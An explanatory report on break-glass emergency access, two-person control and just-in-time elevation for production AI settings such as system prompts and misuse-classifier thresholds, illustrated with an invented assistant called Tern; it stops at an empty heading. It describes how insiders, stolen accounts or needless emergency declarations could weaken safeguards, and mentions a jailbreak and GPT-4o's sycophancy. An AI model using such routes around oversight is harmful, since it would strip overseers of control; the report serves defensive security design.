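# Break-glass emergency access to production AI configuration, and its review after the fact

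## Production AI configuration and the two-person rule

Production AI configuration consists of the settings that shape how a deployed AI system behaves without retraining the model. It includes the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, the score at which a safety filter blocks a request, the rules that decide which model answers, and the switches that turn features on and off. A change to these settings normally needs a second person's approval before it takes effect. Many companies also have break-glass access, which lets someone deliberately bypass normal authorization in an emergency. Its use is recorded and later reviewed.

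### What the configuration contains

A system prompt is text that a model receives before anything the user types. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the web, desktop and mobile apps for Claude, the company's family of models, use one at the start of every conversation. It supplies current facts and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively, and the company updates it from time to time. Small changes in wording can have measurable effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to keep text between steps even shorter. The company had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and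 the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A misuse classifier is a model that estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful, and the filter threshold is the score at which the system steps in. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that scores each reply from 0.0 to 1.0 for each type of harm and sorts the scores into four levels, from negligible to high. Developers who build on Google's Gemini models set these thresholds themselves. A medium-scoring reply gets through if the developer blocks only the high level, but not if the developer blocks "low and above". According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and developers cannot adjust the protections against core harms such as content that endangers children.

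AI companies set thresholds for their own classifiers too, usually based on how many refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran their final system silently alongside live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%. That improvement came from redesigning the system. Lowering any one classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more people who meant no harm.

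Routing rules decide which model or server handles a request. When the automated checks on Claude Opus 5 flag a request to write code that breaks into other software, the request can fall back to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August 2025, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

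A feature flag is a switch that turns part of an installed piece of software on or off. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag in Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines. The resulting disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2025). An AI company might use feature flags to turn web search or a classifier on or off.

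Some of these settings govern safeguards, the parts of a deployed system meant to prevent harmful use or output. Settings determine whether a misuse classifier runs, on whose traffic, and at what threshold. Under Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, the company can exempt vetted customers from certain classifier actions, and it reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on if it finds signs of misuse. An engineer with permission to edit such settings can therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the model.

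### Why one edit reaches everyone within seconds

A new model has to go through training, testing and release, but a setting is a value that servers look up while they work. To change it, an engineer writes a new value to a shared store, which copies it to every server. Each server uses the new value from its next request onwards.

Cloudflare (2025), which relays traffic for many websites, has published a timeline of one such change. At 08:47 UTC on 5 December 2025, its engineers switched off an internal testing tool through a system that sends settings to all its servers at once. The change had reached every server by 08:48. It triggered an old bug, and servers began returning errors to customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Service recovered at 09:12, after engineers reversed the change. Google had a similar failure in June 2025, when a faulty policy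 entry spread worldwide within seconds, according to an incident report that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

This speed is a design choice. In a later post, Cloudflare called near-instant deployment useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026 it was releasing most configuration changes in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. AI developers sometimes stage changes too. Anthropic updated a biology classifier for its Fable models on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with the versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

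A bad change to a model's behaviour can be harder to spot than a crashed server. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident within three minutes, whereas Claude Code users kept receiving replies, but of lower quality. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before it answers. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April after complaints. Two other changes also made answers worse for part of that spring, each for a different slice of traffic, and Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

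### Two-person control, step by step

Because a single edit can travel so far, companies put a second person in its path. Two-person control is a rule that no change takes effect until someone other than its author has approved it. Google has described its own version in some detail. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, set out good practice for distributing a configuration file, and Google, in a document last updated in May 2024, explains how the company enforces approval for code and configuration alike. Put together, the process has four steps:

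1. The author edits the file in a version control system, which keeps every earlier version and records who changed what.
2. A reviewer, who must be someone else, reads the change and approves or rejects it.
3. An automatic check at deployment confirms that the configuration went through the required process. At Google, a program cannot obtain the credentials it needs to run until it passes this check, even if the person deploying it has permission to deploy.
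4. The rollout begins with a small group of servers, known as canaries. If they stay healthy, software pushes the change to the rest gradually.

The automatic check matters most for enforcement, because without it a hurried engineer can ignore two-person control. Google also re-examines running programs at least once a day to catch any non-compliant ones that got through. The company built this system mainly to protect user data. Services that handle no sensitive data can run with fewer controls, and Google uses alternative controls for iterative machine-learning work, which it considers a poor fit for human review before each deployment. A system prompt or classifier threshold stored in a file could go through the same four steps.

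The rules AI developers have published for themselves are narrower. Anthropic said in 2025 that any employee who needs access to model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, must use a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second person's authorization. The permission then expires automatically. The rule does not cover prompts or thresholds. In April 2026, the company announced that it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it had built tools to make prompt edits easier to review and audit.

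Security engineers call access unilateral if one person can use it without anyone else's approval, and standing if a person holds it all the time, whether or not they need it. Access is often both, but it can be only one. An engineer who can propose a threshold change at any time, but needs a colleague to approve each one, has standing access that is not unilateral. If an engineer can edit the threshold alone but only for a single night shift, that access is unilateral but not standing. Permanent permission to edit the threshold alone is both, and two-person control exists largely to make such permission rare.

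Barrett and colleagues note that companies often ask for a second person's consent only when somebody joins a privileged group. Requiring approval for a specific, narrow action gives a stronger guarantee, because the approver can see exactly what will happen.

### Mistakes, insiders and stolen accounts

The usual reason to require a second person is to catch mistakes. Barrett and colleagues ask readers how many of the commands they type during an outage are one typo away from making it worse. A reviewer will catch some of these errors and miss others. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear a model's old reasoning once, after a session had sat idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn too, and the tool became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and multiple layers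 of testing, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The rule also hinders malicious insiders, such as an employee who wants to switch off a safeguard or add an unauthorized instruction to a system prompt. Unauthorized edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok became public in 2025. Under two-person control, the insider has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and both risk exposure. This protection depends on the reviewer being free to refuse, and Barrett and colleagues write that the system has little value if nobody can say no. An engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

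An attacker who steals an employee's credentials looks like an insider to the software and can do whatever that employee can do alone. Requiring a second approval forces the attacker to compromise another person or to write a change good enough to pass review. This protection is weaker when the author and reviewer use the same centrally managed type of computer, because an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into both. For very risky operations, Google's engineers therefore recommend a further confirmation from a separate, hardened phone.

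### The cost in time

These safeguards take time. The reviewer has to be awake, reachable and familiar enough with the system to judge the change. Tests have to run, and a gradual rollout is deliberately slow. Barrett and colleagues accept that approval steps can hurt productivity, especially when people must wait for them. The remedies Anthropic adopted after its troubles with Claude Code add more delay, since they include wider testing and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it spreads. On an ordinary day, delaying a prompt edit by a few hours does little harm.

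Waiting for a second person's approval does much more harm during an outage, because users go without the service until the fix arrives. Active abuse creates the same pressure, for example when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, and starts to use or share it. In 2025 Anthropic said it aimed to reinforce its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks within days to weeks. Lowering a classifier's threshold or adding a line to the system prompt can take effect much sooner. OpenAI used configuration for a quick fix in April 2025, in a case that involved neither an outage nor abuse. An update released on 25 April had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to a company statement quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. It began withdrawing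 the update on Monday 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Quick protective changes can themselves cause harm. Cloudflare's engineers caused the December 2025 outage while trying to shield customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They rolled out the main protective change gradually, but a side change to a testing tool that had no effect on customers went out instantly and broke the network. The engineers had followed a standard procedure throughout. A gradual rollout of the side change would have stopped the damage early.

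### An invented example

This report illustrates its later arguments with a fictional assistant called Tern, and every detail about Tern is made up.

Tern answers questions for the general public. It has a system prompt, which tells it how to behave, and a misuse classifier, which gives each request a score between 0 and 1. Tern blocks any request that scores above 0.80. Lowering this threshold is a tightening change, because it makes the safeguard stricter. Raising it, or switching the classifier off, is a loosening change. Both kinds of change need a second engineer's approval, an automatic check and a staged rollout, which together take about 40 minutes in office hours and longer at night. One on-call engineer looks after the system overnight.

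At 3 a.m., a faulty classifier update starts giving harmless requests scores of 0.90, and Tern refuses nearly everyone. The engineer could restore service at once by switching the classifier off, but that would remove Tern's main protection against misuse. On another night, people on a public forum share a jailbreak that lowers the scores of dangerous requests to about 0.70. The engineer wants to lower the threshold to 0.60 to catch these requests, although Tern would then refuse many legitimate users until morning. In both cases, the colleague who could approve the change is asleep.

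Most companies would want an engineer to be able to change production AI configuration in an emergency at night, when no reviewer is available. But the engineer could use the same bypass in the afternoon, when the reviewer is only busy and the change is only overdue. It is unclear whether a company can allow a bypass without it becoming the usual way to make changes.

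## What break-glass access is and what it is not

Break-glass access is a bypass that works only after the user declares an emergency. The system records who used it, when, and what they did, and someone other than the user later reviews the case.

A company has to set up the bypass in advance and decide who may use it and when. An engineer who uses it therefore has general permission to act in emergencies, but nobody has approved the particular change.

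### From fire alarms to hospitals and software

Barrett and colleagues explain that the name comes from fire alarms marked "break glass in case of emergency". Anyone can break the pane, but it is hard to do by accident, and the broken glass shows that someone has done it.

Makers of medical equipment were using the term "break-glass" by 2004. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from American, European and Japanese trade associations, described emergency access for operators who could not log in normally to a records system or a machine that collects medical data. It addressed failures of authentication, the step in which a system checks who a user is.

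Hospitals also applied the term to authorization, where a system decides what a known person may do. *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* (Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2008) calls breaking the glass an established pattern in healthcare. Its example is a nurse who, in an emergency, needs patient data that she cannot see in her normal work. Hospitals give her access because nothing should interfere with care. The paper warns that the practice becomes a weak point if it is used routinely.

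A post on a healthcare privacy blog, *Break-Glass* (2022), uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where a patient has asked to keep some information confidential and an authorized clinician judges that the hidden information may bear on safety. Billing staff can never break the glass. Emergency-room work does not count, because clinicians there tend to have elevated privileges already and can often stabilize a patient without any medical history. The post also discusses the design problem of whether to tell clinicians that hidden information exists. Some clinicians who know about it focus on it too much, while those who do not know may break the glass on a hunch and find nothing new, which leaves more cases to investigate.

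In software operations, Barrett and colleagues define a break-glass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorization system completely. Their main example is a bad update that makes the authorization system deny access to people who should have it, so engineers have to bypass the system to repair it. They recommend restricting the mechanism to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use closely, and testing it regularly. Break-glass access is often unilateral, but they also count some two-person procedures, such as a colleague approving broad access for a very unusual task that no existing workflow covers.

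Hospital staff mostly break the glass to read a record, whereas an engineer at an AI company would do it to change a setting. Unlike the disclosure of a record, the change can be reversed, but until then it can affect every user.

### The HIPAA and NIST wording

American hospitals must by law have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". This requirement is in the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), according to the July 2026 text of *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The same section requires a unique identifier for each user and a way to record and examine activity in the systems that hold the data.

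Hospitals work out most of the detail themselves. The *HIPAA Security Series* (2005), guidance from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says they must decide which situations call for emergency access, such as a disaster that knocks out electrical power, and write the procedures beforehand. Access controls are still necessary in an emergency, though they may be very different from the normal ones. CMS also notes that the rule does not specify what data the logs must contain or how often anyone should review them, so a hospital can comply without reviewing each emergency use, which falls short of break-glass access as defined above.

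The US health department proposed extensive changes to the Security Rule in January 2025, but the present wording remains in force. The department now projects final action in July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control that more closely matches break-glass access. Control AC-3(10) reads "Employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms", and each organization specifies the conditions that permit an override and the roles that may use it. NIST gives two examples of such conditions, a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organization's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions.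 A minor revision of the catalogue in August 2025 left the control unchanged. The catalogue also covers two-person control, and advises organizations to consider the risks of requiring it where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

HIPAA doesn't apply to a chatbot's filter threshold, but an AI company could directly fill in the blanks NIST leaves for the role and conditions. For Tern, the invented assistant, the role might be the overnight on-call engineer, and the conditions might be an outage or active abuse when no reviewer is awake.

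### Denials that nobody can override

NIST's wording leaves open whether an override should reach everything. Ardagna and colleagues propose that it should not. Their system sorts requests into four "policy spaces" and checks them in order:

1. Authorized accesses. If a rule for normal work permits the request, the system grants it.
2. Denied accesses. If a rule forbids the request, the system refuses it, and no emergency changes that.
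3. Planned exceptions. These rules cover unusual requests that the hospital can foresee. The system refuses a request that breaks any applicable restriction. If the request meets every restriction and at least one authorization, the system grants it and carries out any attached duty, such as notifying the patient's doctor.
4. Unplanned exceptions. The system grants every request that gets this far, logs it and alerts a supervisor. Only here does the user break the glass.

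In the third space, the system refuses any request that fails a restriction (an "only if" condition), but a request that fails an authorization (an "if" condition) can still pass to the fourth space, where the system grants everything. Under the paper's sample rules, a nurse may read the records of patients outside her care in an emergency if she fills in a privacy form, and only if she is on duty. The system refuses an off-duty nurse, but a nurse on duty who skips the form may still get in through the fourth space. A company that wants a condition to hold in every emergency therefore has to write it as a restriction or a denial.

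In the paper's worked case, a four-year-old boy's injuries lead his doctor to suspect abuse. A police officer asks for the boy's records, and the request matches a planned exception for criminal investigations. A social worker's request matches no rule, so the system grants it as an unplanned exception and alerts the supervisor. Since such requests are common, the supervisor can write a planned exception for future ones. If an employee were instead found selling patient data to an insurer, the supervisor would add a rule denying such access. Ardagna and colleagues expect this sorting to reduce break-glass use considerably, but did not test the design in a hospital.

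The system checks for an authorization before it checks for a denial, so a denial has no effect on someone whose normal permissions already cover the request. If a Tern administrator may edit any setting, a rule against switching off the misuse classifier will not stop that administrator. The company would have to narrow the administrator's permissions before the rule could have any effect.

The fourth space grants everything because a delay could harm a patient. An AI company has less reason to allow so much, and could permit a short list of emergency changes and refuse the rest. Tern's denied space might include erasing the log of emergency uses, since no outage would require it. It is harder to decide whether to forbid switching off the classifier. If the company forbids this outright, the engineer facing a faulty classifier at 3 a.m. has to find another remedy, such as restoring the classifier's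 previous version, or leave Tern refusing nearly everyone until a colleague wakes up.

### Google's emergency flag, step by step

Google has published an account of a break-glass mechanism for its own software, part of Binary Authorization for Borg, the automatic deployment check described earlier. Borg runs programs on Google's servers. Besides review, the check by default requires that the code come from a build system that records exactly what went into it.

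In an emergency, a developer can override the check with an emergency response flag, and has to submit a justification with the request. The program then starts even if nobody has reviewed its code. The flag is also a backup in case the check itself fails and blocks deployments. Google intends the flag only as a last resort.

The flag overrides the deployment check. A separate rule limits who can deploy programs under a service's identity, typically to the engineers who run that service, and Google does not describe the flag as lifting that rule. The flag is therefore narrower than the complete bypass in Barrett and colleagues' definition.

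When a developer uses the flag, the system logs details of the program, the justification, and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. A reviewer can use the snapshot to see exactly what ran. Finding out what ran is much harder if breaking the glass opens an interactive session, in which an engineer can type any command. The log may then show only that the session began, and Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools for recording sessions.

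Google re-examines running programs daily, including those deployed with the flag. If a program does not meet current policy, the system notifies the service's owners so that they can reduce the risk. Google does not describe an automatic shutdown, so an unreviewed program could apparently keep running if the owners ignored the notices.

Tern could use the same design for its threshold. The engineer would attach a flag and a reason to the change, and the system would save the old and new values and alert the security team and the classifier's owners. But a daily check would be too slow, because if the engineer loosened the threshold at 3 a.m., Tern might run with a weakened safeguard for most of a day before the first reminder.

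### Telling it apart from other changes

Several other kinds of change take effect without a second person approving them at the time. They need different responses, so a company has to be able to tell them apart from break-glass access.

Administrators have standing access if they can make a change at any time with their ordinary permissions, without declaring an emergency. A separate control in NIST's catalogue lets privileged administrators switch security filters on and off under conditions the organization sets. This is an ordinary administrative power, even if the system logs every use. Tern's head of operations has standing access if they can raise the threshold alone from an everyday account. The overnight engineer can declare an emergency at any time, but cannot change the threshold alone without declaring one.

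An approved policy exception is a departure from the usual rule that someone agrees to before it takes effect. For example, Google allows lighter controls for services without sensitive data. In rare cases other services can also get an approved exception, which may even turn off the deployment check. Changing a service's rules requires review, and the looser rules then stay in place until someone changes them, whereas the emergency flag is for a particular deployment. If Tern's reviewers agree to exempt a vetted laboratory from the classifier, they have approved an exception. A rule that lets the on-call engineer lower the threshold alone during an attack is less clear-cut, and resembles the planned exceptions of Ardagna and colleagues. Reviewers have approved the rule but not each change made under it, so each change still needs a later review. Temporary grants of privilege can be hard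 to classify too, since some require approval first and others do not.

An automatic rollback restores an earlier version when software detects trouble, and a kill switch turns a feature off at once. Either one is break-glass access only when a person chooses to skip a required approval. Nobody does so in an automatic rollback, because the software follows a rule that engineers approved earlier. If Tern automatically restored the previous classifier whenever the current one refused more than half of all requests, the rollback would fix the faulty update at 3 a.m. without anyone using break-glass access. Using a kill switch is a normal authorized action if the on-call engineer's ordinary permissions allow it. But if switching off the classifier usually needs a second approval, an engineer who does it alone in an emergency is using break-glass access.

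A role that is accidentally too broad can give someone the same power as break-glass access without the alerts. To detect this, a company has to compare the permissions people have with the ones it meant to give them. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing down what each role needs, then testing various actions under that role and comparing the results with the expected ones. Suppose a support worker at Tern changes teams and accidentally gains permission to edit the threshold. The worker's edit would look like any other authorized change, and there would be no declared emergency to review. The company should remove the permission and check how the worker has used it.

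A change is unauthorized if the person who made it had no right to do so, or bypassed both the normal and the emergency path. A Tern engineer who logs in to a server and edits the threshold by hand has made an unauthorized change, even if it stopped a jailbreak and protected users. So has an attacker who uses a stolen emergency password, although the system may have recorded the change as break-glass use. The unauthorized edits to Grok's system prompt also belong in this category.

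Suppose instead that Tern's on-call engineer declares an emergency at 2 p.m. because the reviewer is in a meeting and the change is overdue. The engineer is entitled to use the emergency path and has left a record, so this is still break-glass access, but it is needless because the normal path would have worked in time. Needless use is hard to detect automatically, which is one reason for the later review. *Break-Glass* states that the purpose of examining the log is to find out whether declaring the emergency was necessary and appropriate.

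## Just-in-time elevation, step by step

Just-in-time elevation is a temporary grant of extra privilege. An engineer requests it for a stated reason, and the system removes it when the time limit is reached. Companies use it to replace standing access, so that someone who edits a sensitive setting once a month does not hold the power to edit it all month. If a colleague has to approve the grant, elevation is part of the normal path, and the engineer does not need break-glass access. Some systems let engineers activate the privilege without approval, which makes their access unilateral until the grant expires.

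### Access on demand at Google

Google (2024) calls its version access on demand. It controls membership of production roles, the identities under which programs run on the company's servers. Members of a role can read, change or delete any data that the role owns, and can run code with its authority. Permanent members might abuse these powers or damage a service by accident. But the engineers responsible for a service sometimes need them to repair it, so Google makes the membership temporary instead of abolishing it. A grant goes through these steps:

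1. Google lists an engineer as an eligible member of a role. Eligible members have none of the role's powers, only the right to ask for them.
2. When a task requires those powers, the engineer requests temporary membership, and can ask for only the part of the access that the task needs.
3. The engineer gives a business reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason has to refer to a production emergency that is still going on.
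4. Another authorized person approves or rejects the request.
5. After approval, the engineer becomes a member of the role for a limited time, typically less than a day.
6. Google monitors the grant and everything the engineer does while holding it.
7. When the time runs out, the membership ends and the engineer is merely eligible again.

The approval in step 4 is a form of multi-party authorization, in which software holds a request until another authorized person accepts it. Two-person control uses the same mechanism, but with access on demand the approver accepts a membership rather than a particular change. If a colleague approves a two-hour grant to edit Tern's classifier settings, the engineer can change the threshold five times without asking again.

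Barrett and colleagues recommend temporary access mainly where a company lacks finer control over each action. They note that companies can also grant it on a schedule, such as for the length of an on-call shift. Tern's overnight engineer might then gain the role at 10 p.m. and lose it at 6 a.m. without requesting anything. Either way, the company has a record of who held the privilege and when, and can see which tasks keep requiring it.

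Google says grants for its most sensitive roles are exceedingly rare, but gives no figures. Its services have adopted these controls at different speeds. Google requires a second person's approval for the most security-critical services even in an emergency, except in a lockout.

### Activating a role without approval

Microsoft offers a similar system, Privileged Identity Management (PIM), to organizations that use its cloud services. According to Microsoft, a user picks one of the roles they are eligible for, passes an extra identity check, enters a reason and selects "Activate". The user can also limit the grant to particular resources or schedule it to start later. PIM adds the role within seconds and removes it within seconds of the grant expiring.

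Approval is optional in PIM, unlike in Google's access on demand. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes it as a setting that administrators can turn on for each role, with no default approvers. If the setting is off, users can activate the role without anyone's approval. In one of Microsoft's sample requests, a user asks for an administrator role for five hours, and the reply shows the status "Granted" and an empty approval field.

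Administrators can also require a reason or a ticket number, and can set the longest activation at anything from 1 to 24 hours. They can also leave a person permanently active in a role, which is standing access. PIM does not check ticket numbers against any ticketing system, so a user can enter anything. Barrett and colleagues prefer "structured justifications", which software can compare with real records, although they warn that building the checks takes extra work. Tern's system could refuse a grant unless the engineer cited an open incident.

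If a role requires approval, Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers. People cannot approve their own requests, and a service principal, an identity that software uses, cannot approve requests at all, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*. Approvers have 24 hours to respond, and customers cannot change this limit. That is reasonable for planned work, but at 3 a.m., with the approver asleep and Tern refusing nearly everyone, the engineer could be waiting until morning.

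Removing a role does not always end access at once. Some applications store a user's role and may keep letting that person in after the role has expired. A company that grants temporary permission to edit filter thresholds should therefore check the permission at every edit.

Official advice is stricter for the most powerful roles. The Global Administrator role has unrestricted control over an organization's Microsoft environment. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a security baseline for Microsoft's identity service that requires approval and an alert every time someone activates this role. CISA requires approval partly because a request can reveal an attack in progress. It also forbids permanent active assignments to highly privileged roles, except for emergency accounts and some accounts that software uses. Microsoft also advises requiring approval for Global Administrator,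 because attackers could otherwise quickly take over everything the organization runs in its Microsoft environment.

AI agents can now request elevation as well. Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*, in the edition for Azure's Chinese service, describes a preview feature that lets an agent hold an eligible role and activate it through a programming interface. The sample request is for ten minutes of access. The role's policy still determines whether the agent needs approval and how long it can keep the role. In another optional feature, Microsoft's Copilot reads a user's stated reason and suggests a less powerful role that would be enough for the task. The user decides whether to switch.

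OpenAI's own system, AccessManager, gives researchers and developers time-limited access with no more privilege than they need, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. More than one person has to approve access to unreleased model weights. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* lists further goals for the new manager: to replace "broad standing privilege", give agents time-limited permission for specific actions, and keep break-glass access exceptional. The advertisement describes what OpenAI wants to build, and does not mention system prompts or filter thresholds.

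### Safe proxies

A temporary role still gives an engineer every power that belongs to the role. A safe proxy, a program that runs commands on an engineer's behalf, can limit those powers by accepting only the commands its rules allow. The production system rejects direct connections, so engineers normally have to go through the proxy. The proxy can run harmless commands, such as showing how much memory a service is using, without approval, and require a second person to approve riskier ones, such as deleting files. Someone who steals an engineer's account can then run only the harmless commands without a second person's approval.

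Google published a case study of one such program, Tool Proxy, in 2020. Google's administrators do most of their work by typing commands, and a command with the wrong target can shut down several services at once. Adding safeguards to each tool separately would have been difficult and expensive, so Google built a single proxy to run the tools. In the worked example, an engineer enters a command to stop a running program:

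1. The engineer's computer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for a member of a separate group of lead administrators to approve it.
4. After approval, the proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

The lead administrator therefore approves a single command, the kind of narrow approval that Barrett and colleagues prefer. A proxy can also limit how fast changes are made. For example, if an engineer orders too many servers to restart, the proxy can restart them gradually, which leaves time to notice the mistake.

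A fixed list of commands works only for problems someone foresaw. For unexpected failures, Google has another kind of proxy that can run a command outside the usual procedures once an authorized colleague has approved it. Proxies take work to maintain, and an error in their rules can block a necessary command or permit a dangerous one. If the proxy fails, engineers lose their normal access. Google runs several copies to make this less likely, and keeps a break-glass route around the proxy for emergencies.

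A proxy for Tern might offer three commands: show the current threshold, set a new one, and restore the previous version of the classifier. Anyone on the team could run the first without approval, but the other two would require it. The proxy could also reject impossible values, such as a threshold of 8.0 from an engineer who meant 0.80.

Google introduced safe proxies as part of a broader programme called Zero Touch Prod, which requires every production change to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) reports Google's estimate that the programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. Engineers decided which kinds of outage the programme might affect, applied those criteria to a sample of incident reports, and extrapolated the result to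 the rest. They found that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the programme. However, the 13% is Google's own judgement about past outages, and the company did not measure an actual fall in outages. The figure also covers the whole programme, so it does not show how much the proxies contributed.

### Google's four-step order

In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) described how their team chooses among these methods. Both were site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep Google's services running, and they worked on privacy and security. Their team ranks four ways of changing production, from the least direct access to the most. Engineers start with the least direct and move to the next only if they have a good reason.

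1. Automation makes the change without anyone having to start it. When the team installs new machines, for example, software finds them and updates the network settings. This delays the machines' first use by several days, but the team prefers the delay to the errors that come with manual updates.
2. A person uses a guided tool that restricts what they can do. One of the team's release tests requires somebody to press a physical button on a security device. The tool leads the tester through the test and then lets them approve the release.
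3. A person runs a command that a peer has approved. The engineer sends the command and a reason to a colleague, whose approval allows the engineer to run that command once. The team mostly uses this during incidents, for example to redirect traffic away from a failing region. Approval takes about a minute.
4. A person breaks the glass and changes production directly.

The team tries to move work up the list over time. If no automation exists for a task, the engineers file a request to build it, and if the automation should have handled the task but did not, they report a bug. But an engineer still uses peer-approved commands to replace some of the team's credentials periodically, because automating this would save only a couple of hours a year.

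Break-glass access is available only when an incident requires an immediate change, the team's tools are unavailable or unable to make that change, the peer-approval process is also unavailable, and the engineer is someone who should have access to the affected system in the first place. The Tern engineer with an overdue change at 2 p.m. would not qualify. The 3 a.m. case is less clear, because the approval software works but nobody is awake to use it.

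Beekley and Bird's team logs and audits every emergency use, and practises the procedure regularly so people remember how it works. The team began enforcing the four-step order as a policy at the start of 2022. Its manual production access fell by half compared with the previous year, and nobody on the team still had standing unilateral access.

The speakers used "manual production access" to mean commands that a peer had approved, so the result does not show whether break-glass use changed. They gave no counts and did not compare their team with one that had kept its old methods. Part of the fall might have occurred because fewer tasks needed manual work that year. Beekley also told the audience that the talk reflected their own teams' experience and did not necessarily describe how other Google engineers worked.

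### How much exposure a short grant removes

Suppose 20 engineers have standing access to Tern's classifier settings. Over a 168-hour week, they hold 20 × 168 = 3,360 person-hours of access. If the company replaces this with just-in-time elevation, and engineers use six two-hour grants a week, the total falls by more than 99%, to 6 × 2 = 12 person-hours. Outside those 12 hours, an engineer who pastes a command into the wrong window cannot change Tern's settings by accident, and someone who steals an engineer's account must obtain a grant before changing them.

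The saving depends on how long engineers keep the role active. If all 20 activate it for eight hours every working day, the total is 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 person-hours a week. That is still less than a quarter of the original total, but every engineer has the role active throughout the working day.

Czapiński and Wolafka instead calculated risk from the number of people with access. They assumed, as an illustration, that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such outage among *n* engineers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is just under 1.4% for a team of 14, but more than 75% for 1,400 engineers across 100 services. For Tern's 20 engineers, the formula gives about 2%, however long each of them holds access. Shorter grants reduce this risk only if they make each engineer less likely to cause an outage.

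Temporary grants may not reduce the risk of mistakes much, because engineers hold them while they are changing things. Elevation can stop an engineer who is working on something else from changing Tern's threshold by accident, but an engineer with a grant to edit the threshold can still enter the wrong number. Two hours is also long enough to do serious damage. Czapiński and Wolafka's examples include a typo in the name of a group of servers and a hastily written script that affects every machine immediately.

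The effects of a grant can also outlast it. If an engineer raises Tern's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 during a two-hour grant, the system removes the engineer's permission when the grant ends but leaves the weaker safeguard in place. The company could prevent this by making the new setting expire too. Attackers can also use a brief grant to gain lasting access. Google warns that someone with direct command-line access to a production service could steal credentials or establish a permanent foothold, and Microsoft similarly warns that a rogue Global Administrator could create back doors.

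Just-in-time elevation offers much less protection if the system approves every request automatically. An attacker who steals any of the 20 accounts could then request the role, type "investigating outage" as the reason, and raise the threshold a minute later. An extra identity check might stop the attacker, but unless administrators require a fresh check, PIM may skip it if the user has already passed one in the same session. Although engineers use the role for only 12 hours a week, an attacker could activate it at any hour. A human approver who accepts every request without reading it adds little protection. The request then leaves a record that may help investigators afterwards, but it does not prevent the change.

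## When no second person can approve

Peer approval works only if a colleague answers and the software that carries the answer is running. Without both, an engineer has to act alone or wait. The argument for letting the engineer act alone, which makes emergency access unilateral, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms grow by the minute, so waiting for approval is costly.
2. A second approver may be unreachable.
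3. The approval system can fail along with everything else.
4. Therefore, at least one person should be able to make an emergency change without anyone's approval.

All three premises are sometimes true, but a company can often deal with the problem in other ways, such as putting more people on call or building a second approval system.

### What a delay costs

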